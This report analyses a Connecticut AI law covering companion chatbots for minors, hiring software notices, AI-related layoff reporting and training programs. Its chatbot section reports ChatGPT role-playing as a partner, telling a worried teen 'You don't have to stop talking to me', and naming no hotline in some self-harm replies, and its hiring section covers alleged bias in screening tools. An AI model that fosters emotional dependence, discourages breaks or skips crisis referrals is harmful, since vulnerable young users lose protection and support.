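| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult, all 201 prompts | 87% | 94% |
| Gave any resource, suicide and self-harm prompts | 88% | 88% |
| Named a crisis hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts | 88% | 77% |

The last row matters most for Connecticut because the Act requires referrals to include 988. After the launch, 23% of replies to the suicide and self-harm prompts named no hotline. Some of those prompts may not have "clearly" indicated a risk, but a similar result in 2027 would give the attorney general a reason to ask for OpenAI's evidence. The low overall hotline figure matters less because many of the other prompts concerned conditions such as depression or mania, which do not by themselves trigger the duty to refer.

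ChatGPT refused every direct request for sexual or romantic roleplay. But when testers asked questions like "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner would. It also told a tester whose friends worried about how much the tester talked to it, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That reply could count under the Act as discouraging a break, if the attorney general could show the necessary intent.

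OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026). The two rounds of tests ran weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain some differences. The institute also did not measure how well its graders agreed. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) disclosed that the institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it tests. These limits make the before-and-after comparison less certain, but they do not explain the replies that named no hotline.

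Short tests may make chatbots look safer than they are. Common Sense Media (2025) found in an earlier assessment that safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer, and many teenagers have long conversations with chatbots.

### How California and New York compare

California and New York passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and both are in force. The table compares those laws, as first enacted, with Connecticut's.

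| | Connecticut | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2027 | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Protocol for users at risk | Suicide, self-harm and imminent violence | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Repeated notice that it is AI | Hourly for minors, every three hours for adults, if it could pass for human | Every three hours for known minors | Every three hours for everyone |
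| Sexual content for minors | No romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction | No sexually explicit images or urging a minor to have sex | No specific rule |
| Listed manipulative techniques | Eight, for minors | None | None |
| Annual report to the state | No | From July 2027 | No |

Connecticut is stricter on romance and manipulation, and its age test also covers users whom the operator has reason to believe are minors. California will have more information about how the rules work, because its operators must report how often they refer users to crisis services. California also lets injured users sue, while Connecticut's Act leaves enforcement to its attorney general. The states' filing in the Character.AI case listed California and New York among the states whose chatbot laws take effect in January 2027, so both have presumably added rules since.

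A company could meet most of the three laws' basic duties with one national design that includes a permanent label and a good crisis protocol. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* noted that Washington and Georgia use the same one-hour and three-hour intervals as Connecticut. The rules on romance and manipulation are harder to standardize because they affect how a companion talks throughout a conversation.

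### Are the terms too vague?

The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the Act does not define "evidence-based methods" or "clinical best practices", so operators may not know which detection tools or clinical advice are sufficient. The term "excessively praising" is even vaguer. If a chatbot tells a nervous 14-year-old that her essay is wonderful, the praise could be kind or manipulative, and the words alone may not show which.

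Medical negligence law also judges doctors by professional standards that statutes do not spell out, but doctors have had decades to develop those standards, and chatbot companies have had only a few years. Operators must publish their protocols, so the attorney general and outside experts can at least compare them and more easily identify a company that does much less than its rivals. Guidance from the attorney general before January would help smaller companies most.

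### Would teenagers lose useful support?

The Act defines mental health services to include counseling, peer support and anything else that would require a license if a person did it. Comforting a boy after a breakup is probably allowed, but a month of nightly advice about his anxiety looks more like counseling. A cautious company might stop its chatbot from discussing feelings with minors, or ban minors altogether, which would hurt teenagers who have nobody else to talk to.

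Guessing ages makes this worse, because a company that wrongly treats an adult as a child may withhold help the adult wants. OpenAI lets such adults get full access by proving their age through an outside service, but they must give up some privacy to do so.

However, the Act allows products built to offer mental health support. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some apps designed for teenagers' mental health phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a serious disclosure. In a separate test, more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts linked to parents produced no alert. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts had been linked for less time. Still, specialized apps may serve a teenager in crisis better than a general chatbot, if the teenager is willing to use them.

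Chatbots can also refer users to crisis resources too often. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention disorders that did not need one. A teenager who sees the same hotline message every day may stop reading it, so a good detector has to avoid false alarms as well as missed crises.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict speech because of its content. If a companion chatbot's replies are speech, parts of section 6 may be open to constitutional challenge because they forbid particular kinds of reply.

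Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let the Setzer suit against Character.AI proceed. She declined to hold at that early stage that a language model's output is speech, but she allowed the company to raise its users' First Amendment rights. Her decision does not bind other courts. In a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow has since told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In September, OpenAI had asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the same shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

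Connecticut's required notices would probably survive a legal challenge, because courts usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. States also have more power to keep sexual material from minors than from adults.

The ban on romantic interaction is harder to defend when nothing sexual is involved. A 15-year-old can legally read a love story. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and it rejected the argument that games deserve less First Amendment protection because players take part in them.

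Connecticut could reply that people wrote the dialogue in those games, while no person chooses a companion chatbot's words. It could also argue that a chatbot that acts hurt when a child tries to leave is using a sales tactic rather than expressing an idea. That argument supports the rules against guilt, isolation and pressure to buy things much better than it supports the rule against "excessively praising". A company challenging section 6 would probably start with that rule or the ban on romance.

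## What must employers and makers of hiring software do?

Sections 7 to 14 of the Act contain the rules on hiring software. Starting October 1, 2027, employers must give notice before a decision, and the software's maker must supply the facts for that notice. The Act sets no standard for how accurate or fair the software has to be. Connecticut's discrimination law still governs that question, and sections 13 and 14 changed that law slightly on October 1, 2026.

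### Which software counts

The rules apply to any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that is a "substantial factor" in an employment-related decision. The Act does not exempt small employers.

The Act exempts spreadsheets, calculators, databases and similar everyday programs unless they make or materially influence a decision. A spreadsheet that adds up test scores and sorts the candidates could therefore be covered. The Act also exempts purely descriptive statistics that nobody relies on to decide, and anything that plays an incidental part in a decision, which probably includes the video-call service an employer uses for interviews.

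An employment-related decision uses a person's data to hire, promote, discipline or discharge that person, renew their employment, select them for training, or set their tenure or terms of work. The definition excludes minor changes to someone's tasks or hours, as well as decisions about health and safety, scheduling and planning, and productivity monitoring. The Act expressly excludes scheduling decisions, although CBIA warned employers that the rules could reach scheduling algorithms.

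The exclusion for productivity monitoring is harder to apply. Suppose a warehouse's software counts the boxes each worker packs per hour, and the manager dismisses the five slowest workers. The employer could call this productivity monitoring. The attorney general could reply that it is a decision to discharge people, and the exclusion covers only decisions about the monitoring itself. The text does not settle the point, but the attorney general's reading seems better, since an employer could otherwise avoid the rules on dismissal by dismissing people for low measured output.

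A substantial factor is one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision about an individual in the state. An employer cannot always know in advance whether a factor will do so. If a recruiter reads every résumé and also sees a score, the score may change the result for some applicants but not others. Because the notice has to come before the decision, a cautious employer will send it to every applicant.

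It is also unclear how far the rules apply outside Connecticut. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, a law firm's guide for employers, says the Act covers employers that accept applications from Connecticut residents. But the Act gives an "employee or applicant for employment in the state" the right to notice, which more naturally describes a job in Connecticut than an applicant who lives there. On that reading, a Stamford resident who applies for a job in Manhattan would have no right to notice.

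### What employers and software makers owe

The employer's main duty is a written notice to each applicant or employee before the decision. It must disclose:

- that the employer uses hiring software
- what the software is for and what kind of decision the employer is making
- the software's trade name
- the categories of personal data it will analyze, and how it will assess them in reaching a decision
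- the sources of those data
- how to contact the employer

The Act does not specify how long before the decision an employer must give notice, so the employer could probably put the notice on the application page. New York City requires ten business days' notice.

A second duty applies when people deal with the software directly, such as when a chatbot interviews them. The employer must make sure they are told in plain language that they are dealing with software, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

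Both duties apply to an employer who "deploys" the software, meaning puts it into use, on or after October 1, 2027. They probably also apply to an employer that installed its software in 2025 and still uses it after that date. The notice section describes deploying software "to generate any output" for a decision, which suggests that each use counts as deployment. Such an employer might still argue that it deployed the software too early for the rules to apply.

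The software's developer must give the employer all the information needed for these disclosures, but only if someone advertised, configured, sold or licensed the software to influence employment decisions. This leaves a gap for general chatbots. If the owner of a small bakery pastes 30 résumés into ChatGPT and asks for the best five, the bakery must provide 30 notices. OpenAI probably doesn't have to give the bakery any information for them, because it sells ChatGPT as a general tool. The owner would still have to explain how the chatbot assesses personal data, with no good way of finding out.

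A developer may take over the employer's duties through a binding contract that clearly lists which duties the developer takes on. Such contracts could save a lot of work, since one developer could write a notice for thousands of customers.

Neither employers nor developers have to disclose trade secrets, but anyone who withholds information on this ground must tell the intended recipient and give the basis for withholding it. A developer might refuse to tell an employer how its software weighs different parts of a résumé, and the employer would then tell applicants only that it cannot give them that information. The fourth item in the notice, on how the software assesses applicants' data, is the most likely to be incomplete.

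### One applicant and a ranking tool

Suppose a 52-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job at a New Haven hospital in November 2027. The hospital receives 400 applications. Its software compares each résumé with the job posting and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 60 résumés. The bookkeeper ranks 130th, so nobody reads hers.

On the application page, she sees the software's name and a statement that the hospital uses it to help choose whom to interview. She also learns that the software takes her education, work history and skills from her résumé and compares them with the posting. The page includes an email address for questions.

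She does not learn her rank, or that the recruiter stopped at 60. Perhaps the software misread a date and recorded a two-year employment gap that she never had. The hospital does not have to tell her this or let her correct it. If she asks for a human to read her résumé, the hospital can refuse. She also has no right to apply without being ranked.

If the hospital had sent her no notice, only the attorney general could sue over it, and he may first offer the hospital a chance to fix a violation that occurs before 2028. She can bring a discrimination complaint, but to do so she needs to know how people like her fared, which the notice also leaves out.

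### What changed in discrimination law

Employers can break discrimination law in two main ways. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as age or race. Disparate impact means using a method that looks neutral but screens out one group much more than another without a good enough business reason. Disparate impact does not require intent, so it is the more natural claim against software.

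Investigators often start by comparing selection rates. Suppose 200 of the hospital's applicants were 40 or older and 200 were younger, and the top 60 included 20 from the older group and 40 from the younger. The selection rates are 10% for the older group and 20% for the younger. Dividing the first by the second gives an impact ratio of 0.5. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign but not proof, because the younger applicants might have been better qualified for the job.

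Under the Act, using hiring software is no defense to a discrimination complaint, so an employer cannot escape blame by arguing that a vendor's program ranked the applicants. That argument would probably have failed anyway, since employers already answer for the hiring methods they choose. An employer can still argue that the ranking was fair or that the job required what the software measured. Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) therefore overstated the bill's effect when they announced that it bans tools with discriminatory outcomes. The Act did not create a new ban, and a difference in outcomes is not always unlawful.

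The state's human rights commission or a court may also consider evidence of "anti-bias testing", including its quality, how recent it was, what it found and what the employer did about it. If the hospital tested the software in August, found a ratio of 0.5 and had the vendor fix it, the test would count in the hospital's favor, but if the hospital kept using the software without a fix, the test would probably be the best evidence against it. Some lawyers may therefore advise clients not to test, although an employer that never tested will have little evidence to show a court.

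The legislature added these sentences only to the parts of the law on employers. They do not appear in the parts on employment agencies, which often rank candidates for their clients, or on people who "aid" or "abet" discrimination, who might include software vendors. A court probably would not infer that agencies may blame their software, but a sentence covering everyone would have been clearer.

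### What the Act leaves out, and what Colorado kept

Sections 7 to 14 do not require an impact assessment (a written account of a system's risks and how the company will limit them), a bias audit, an explanation after a rejection, a chance to correct data or an appeal to a human. Some summaries suggest otherwise. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* correctly told employers that they need no bias audit, but it listed explanations of adverse decisions and correction of data among the concepts the Act borrows from other laws. Those duties were in the committee's version but not in the final law.

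Colorado's 2024 AI Act went much further than Connecticut's law, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, an idea that Maroney gave up in Connecticut. On May 14, 2026, between the Connecticut House vote and Lamont's signature, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The new law dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time.

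Colorado's replacement law still gives people considerably more protection than Connecticut's does. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law* lists notice, a plain-language explanation, correction of data, "meaningful human review" and a duty to keep records for three years. Colorado's law also covers important decisions about people outside employment.

| | Connecticut | New York City | Colorado's 2026 law |
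|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | October 2027 | July 2023 | January 2027 |
| Notice to the applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent bias audit | No | Every year | No |
| Explanation of the decision | No | No | Yes |
| Right to correct data | No | No | Yes |
| Human review | No | No | Yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start date of Colorado's law.

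In the New Haven example, Colorado's rules would have given the bookkeeper a chance to find the false two-year gap, have it corrected and ask a person to look again, all without an audit. Connecticut could probably have added these rights without bringing back the broad duty of care that Lamont opposed, though employers would have had to handle the requests.

### Do these tools discriminate?

Amazon abandoned an experimental résumé tool in the 2010s after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The program had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. It is hard to know how common such problems are in the products employers buy today, because employers and vendors hold most of the data.

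The largest test so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in San Francisco against a company whose software many large employers use to manage applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and got none of them, with some rejections coming within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so the AI repeats old biases. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only qualifications.

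Hiring software can still discriminate after race and age are removed from its data, because other facts can stand in for them. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. The plaintiffs also say that gaps in a work history can signal illness. Connecticut's notice would do little to reveal this, since "education and work history" accurately describes both the college and the gaps.

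Mobley's 100 rejections suggest that something in his applications counted against him, but not what it was. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, or 7.6%. If each of Mobley's applications had that chance, independently of the others, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be 0.924^100, or roughly 0.04%. But the chances are neither equal nor independent. Someone who applies for jobs that suit him badly will be rejected repeatedly even without bias, and people with many rejections are the most likely to sue.

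Judge Rita Lin has let much of the case proceed without deciding whether the software discriminates. She rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim. On March 6, 2026, she held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants as well as employees bring disparate-impact claims, according to HR Dive (2026). In June she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when both the applicant and the job are outside the state, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that she also let the claim about signs of disability proceed.

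More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of wider classes as well. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group. A hearing is scheduled for March 9, 2027.

Workday's November filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how hard these cases are to prove. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored or screened them, because each employer chooses which features to turn on. It says the plaintiffs' expert could not study age because the data contained no ages. It also points out that plaintiffs report the same silence and rejections from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This last point is weaker than it looks, because everyone who joined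 the case had failed to get jobs. Their reports would show rejections from both groups of employers even if the features hurt their chances.

Connecticut's notice would help with the first of these problems. An applicant who kept the notice could prove that the employer used a named tool in her case. The trade name may be the most useful of the six items, because it could help rejected applicants at different companies discover that the same software ranked them. Applicants cannot sue under the notice rules, but they could use this evidence in discrimination suits.

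State law has also become more important because the federal government has narrowed its own enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs like Mobley can still rely on disparate impact.

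### Do notice rules work?

New York City has the longest record. It began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The audits calculate impact ratios like the one above, but only for race and gender, as *Null Compliance* (2024) noted, so they would not have tested for age, the subject of the 15,000 claims against Workday. The law also doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit.

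Few employers appear to have complied with the city's law. *Null Compliance* checked 391 of them and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The others did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The law applies only when the tool plays the predominant role in a decision. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an employer can stay exempt by making sure that its managers play that role instead.

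The city has also struggled to tell them apart. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same number and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reported that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. The city has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

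Connecticut fixed one of these weaknesses. Its rules apply when software meaningfully alters an outcome, so they cover the usual arrangement, in which software ranks candidates and a manager makes the final choice. But violations are as hard to detect as in New York City, and perhaps harder. New York City's audits are public, so researchers could at least count them. In Connecticut the notices go only to applicants and employees, and a person who receives none cannot tell whether the employer doesn't use such software or has broken the law.

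The attorney general could demand records from large employers or ask vendors for lists of their Connecticut customers. That would probably find more violations than waiting for complaints, which tends to fail when victims don't know a rule was broken. Surveys cited by Claims Journal found that more than 80% of American employers use AI in hiring. So if few Connecticut employers send notices in late 2027, the most likely explanation will be that many have ignored the rules.

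Even when applicants receive the notice, it may change little for them. An applicant who needs a job is unlikely to withdraw because software will rank her, and once most employers use similar software, applying elsewhere would do little to help her avoid it. The stronger reason to require the notice is that it gives regulators and lawyers evidence.

### The cost to employers

CBIA objected that the bill imposed "costly new compliance obligations" and created new legal risk. It listed outside hiring platforms, résumé screening, assessments and performance analytics among the affected products. After the House vote, CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) reported that the association had worked to narrow provisions that "could disrupt innovation, hiring practices, and business operations", and that it still had serious concerns.

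CBIA gave no estimate of the cost in either statement. The notice should cost employers little, because they can write one for each tool and show it to every applicant. The developer has to supply most of the facts, and employers had about 16 months between the signing and the start date. The change to discrimination law adds no paperwork.

The objection is stronger when applied to the first step, in which an employer has to find every program that might influence a decision, including features a vendor turned on in an update and chatbots a manager uses without telling anyone. This is hardest for small employers. Exempting the smallest would have dealt with much of the problem, but it would have left their applicants without notice. Guidance from the attorney general on what counts as a substantial factor would help without depriving any applicants of notice.

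Unclear definitions may also lead employers who aren't sure whether the rules apply to put a vague notice on every job posting. Applicants would then learn to skip it, and a notice that mentions five products without saying which one ranked the applicants would be much less useful as evidence.

### What labor wanted instead

Unions and their allies had a stronger bill to support that session. Senate Bill 435, from the Labor and Public Employees Committee, covered any computational process that "assists in making" an employment decision, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026). Reed Smith's *Connecticut SB 435* noted that the bill covered scheduling and productivity monitoring, as well as tools that analyze an applicant's face or voice during a video interview. The committee approved the bill on March 19.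 It was still on the Senate calendar on May 4, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), and the session ended that week.

Union leaders also wanted a say in whether employers adopt AI. In testimony quoted by the Yankee Institute, a free-market research group, Connecticut AFL-CIO president Ed Hawthorne supported making AI a mandatory subject of bargaining for state and municipal workers. Travis Woodward, who leads a public employees' union, said workers "must have a voice in how these tools are implemented". The Act falls short of that standard because it lets workers know about a tool that may help employers dismiss them but gives them no way to object to it.

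The Act's defenders would reply that discrimination law already forbids the worst results, and that stronger bills failed in 2024 and 2025. The second point is true but explains only why the legislature settled for less. The first is a fair answer about bias, but many of labor's concerns are not about bias. Software can set an exhausting pace or an unpredictable schedule for everyone equally, which discrimination law does not address. The Act's rules do not cover scheduling or productivity monitoring either.

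## What does the law do about layoffs and training?

The Act requires the state to ask large employers about layoffs caused by AI, have a university study AI's effect on jobs, and offer online courses. It does not stop employers from replacing workers with AI or give those workers extra notice or pay.

### The question employers must answer

Since October 1, 2026, section 26 has required any employer that files a federal layoff notice with the Connecticut Department of Labor to also tell the department whether the layoffs "are related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change".

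The federal law is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN*, it covers employers with 100 or more full-time workers. They must give 60 days' notice if, within 30 days, they:

- close a site or an operating unit, and 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs
- lay off 50 to 499 full-time workers who make up at least 33% of the workforce at one site
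- lay off 500 or more full-time workers at one site

Several smaller layoffs within 90 days can count together, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes.

Section 26 adds a question about AI for employers that already have to file a layoff notice. It does not create a new notice, although *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) says that Connecticut employers must issue these notices to evaluate whether job cuts are connected to AI.

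The federal notice goes to the state, the chief local elected official and the workers' union, or to each worker if there is no union. The answer about AI goes only to the department, so a worker could receive the notice without learning that the layoff was related to AI. The separate rules on hiring software, which also cover dismissals, do not start until October 2027.

### What the answers will miss

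Suppose an insurer in Hartford with 1,000 full-time workers at one site buys software that processes claims and lays off 300 of those workers. That is 30% of the site's workforce and fewer than 500 people, so the insurer files no notice and nobody asks it about AI. If it laid off 340 people, it would have to file. It could also cut the same 300 jobs without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

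Most people who lose jobs do not appear in these notices. WARN Firehose (2026), a service that tracks them, counted two Connecticut notices covering 79 workers in the first week of May. In the week of April 25, 2,335 people in the state filed new unemployment claims. The number of workers in the notices varies a lot from week to week. WARN Firehose's *Connecticut Layoffs* (2026) counted three notices covering 1,211 workers in the second week of January, 993 of them in a single retail notice.

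The answers also depend on how each employer reads "related", which the Act does not define. Some cases are easy. According to Karashik (2026), in *100 workers at Bradley International Airport to be laid off in August*, G2 Secure Staff notified the state in June that it would lay off 100 workers at Bradley because it would no longer provide ground handling for Delta. If section 26 had applied then, the company would presumably have answered no.

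The answer is less clear for a call center that uses no AI itself but loses its main client to a chatbot. It can answer no if the words "the employer's use of" also apply to "another technological change". Otherwise, it should probably answer yes, because its client's switch to a chatbot is a technological change. A yes can also be ambiguous, since it could refer to a new packing machine as easily as to AI.

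Section 26 has no penalty for answering falsely or not answering. But the labor commissioner decides what the form looks like and could solve several of these problems without a new law. The commissioner could include separate boxes for AI and other technology, a definition of "related," and a question about which jobs the technology affected.

There is no widely reported count of Connecticut employers' answers about AI since October. The Connecticut Department of Labor's *Connecticut Labor Market Information* links to a public online library of layoff notices. But the Act does not require the department to publish the answers, and they may never appear in the library if the department collects them on a separate form.

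### New York asked first, and nobody said yes

New York has asked employers a similar question since March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). The form they must file at least 90 days before a mass layoff or closure includes a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who check it must name the technology.

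In about a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none checked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). Giella reported the same result in December for "the year since" the change, so her figure may not include later notices.

None of the 160 companies checked the box. If 2% of companies had been both affected by automation and willing to report it, the chance of that result would be 0.98^160, or about 4%, so the true share is probably below 2%. The result doesn't show whether few companies were affected or few were willing to report it.

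National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) considers both explanations. The reasons the companies gave, such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy or relocation, may be the real ones. But New York never amended its statute to include the question about automation, so employers may think answering is optional. They may also not know what counts as automation, or whether it has to be the only cause of the layoffs.

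Other figures suggest that AI is leading to some job losses. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, found that employers had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the United States so far in 2026. That was 21% of all cuts, up from 54,694 cuts at the same point in 2025. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Challenger counts jobs rather than companies, and a few very large layoffs could account for much of its total.

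Neither figure is a good measure of AI's role in layoffs. A company that announces layoffs may want investors to think it is becoming more efficient, so it has a reason to exaggerate the role of AI. On a state form, the same company gains nothing by mentioning AI and risks bad publicity. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two.

California will also ask about AI under Senate Bill 951, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The table compares the three states.

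| | Connecticut | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | October 2026 | March 2025 | July 2027 |
| What employers report | Layoffs "related to" their use of AI or another technological change | Whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed | Layoffs caused by AI or other automated technology |
| Duty written into a statute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Statute requires regular public totals | No | No | Every quarter |

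Connecticut's statute requires employers to say whether layoffs are related to AI, which removes one doubt that employers in New York may have. Its wording is also broad, since a layoff can be related to AI without AI being the main cause. But Connecticut still has to explain what "related" means, and Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". If Connecticut's employers also report almost no AI-related layoffs, the state should not conclude that AI is eliminating almost no jobs.

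A broader approach is to require employers to report how AI affects jobs, not only layoffs. New York's legislature passed a bill to do this, the AI Labor Information Act, in 2026. Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report annually, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). They would report how many people AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut or added, how many jobs it had created, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. Under such a law, the Hartford insurer would have to report its 300 lost jobs, however it cut them. The reports would still depend on employers' honesty. Lawmakers were still urging Governor Hochul to sign the bill in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*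 (2026). In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed requiring companies and federal agencies to report as well. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House version, said it would provide data on hiring shifts and retraining as well as layoffs, according to Giella.

### The University of Connecticut study

Section 29 directs the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy to find better measures. The institute will also help evaluate the state's pilot program for checking AI models. By January 1, 2027, it must report to the legislature's General Law Committee on how AI affects the state's workforce and what the state should do about it.

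The study must assess:

- ways to track layoffs and lost jobs associated with AI
- AI's possible effects on entry-level jobs, on women and on groups that are underrepresented in the workforce
- which data the Labor Department and other agencies already collect that could help
- scenarios in which businesses adopt AI to different degrees

The institute must also recommend what new data to collect, how often the state should analyze and publish them, and how to change training programs and other policies.

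The focus on entry-level jobs is useful because layoff notices are especially weak at tracking them, since a company can stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off. State payroll records may help, because employers already report wages to the state for unemployment insurance. Researchers could use these records to see whether a company hires fewer young people than it used to. The records would not show why, but researchers could compare companies that adopted AI early with similar ones that did not. If employers also had to report job titles, researchers could check whether the losses were in work that AI can do.

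The institute had about seven months between the signing and its deadline, and it will have at most three months of answers under section 26. At two or three notices a week, that would be roughly 26 to 39 notices, too few to show much about any one industry. The report will therefore probably be more useful as a plan for collecting data than as an estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated. Someone would then have to carry out the plan, but the Senate removed a proposed research hub on AI and the workforce from the bill, and section 29 requires only one report.

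### The Connecticut AI Academy

Senator Maroney said the bill would help Connecticut become "the most AI literate state in the nation", according to Connecticut House Democrats. The main program for this is the Connecticut AI Academy. Under section 17, the Board of Regents for Higher Education must establish it by December 31, 2026, on behalf of Charter Oak State College, the state's public online college.

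The academy must offer online courses about AI and its responsible use, promote digital literacy and prepare students for careers in AI. It must also serve several particular groups:

- people aged 13 to 20
- small businesses and nonprofits that want to use AI in marketing and management
- workers, partly through courses that the Labor Department and regional workforce boards can add to their own training programs
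- schoolteachers and administrators, with material developed in consultation with teachers' unions
- organizations that provide free or cheap public internet access, so that they can pass on information and mentor people

Another course must cover "durable skills", following guidance from the Business-Higher Education Forum on the skills people need in an AI economy. People who complete courses will receive certificates or badges. Section 17 does not require the courses to be free.

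Some of these aims may conflict. A shop owner who learns to write advertisements with AI may no longer need to hire someone to write them. But she may also sell more and hire someone else, so the number of jobs could fall or rise.

Several state offices must publicize the academy. From January 1, 2027, the Labor Department must send a notice about it to everyone who claims unemployment benefits. This will probably be the most effective way to reach displaced workers, because it includes people who lost their jobs in layoffs too small for a WARN notice. From that date, the Secretary of the State must also tell small businesses about the courses, the Department of Housing must work with housing authorities to reach residents, and programs that visit new parents at home must inform those parents. The state treasurer must try to reach the parents of children with "baby bonds", money the state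 invests for children from poorer families. The treasurer's duty began on October 1, three months before the academy's deadline.

The Act does not set a target for how many people should take the courses, finish them or find work afterwards, and section 17 does not require anyone to report those numbers. Legislators also removed a target from another training program, which called for a state advisory committee on technology talent to at least double the number of software developers and certain other technology workers at Connecticut businesses by January 2026. The committee must now work with colleges and other trainers to develop AI programs by July 2027, including in prompt engineering (writing instructions that get the desired output from an AI system), but it has no numerical goal. Removing the old target makes sense because its date had passed, but the legislature could have set a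 new one.

The academy also adds to existing efforts. Lockhart (2026), in *CT leaders tout efforts to train workforce in AI*, reports that state leaders have been promoting the Tech Talent Accelerator, which helps colleges partner with businesses. Section 31 of the Act directs the Office of Higher Education to work with an alliance of colleges on matching students with companies' AI projects and on an annual competition to solve problems for state agencies.

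The changes for schools are modest. Computer science is a required subject in public schools, and since July 1, 2026 it has had to include AI and emerging technologies. The Act does not specify a grade or a number of hours, so a school could probably comply with a few lessons. Programs that train teachers must include computer science but can choose whether to cover the responsible use of new technology.

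### Would a short course help someone who lost a job?

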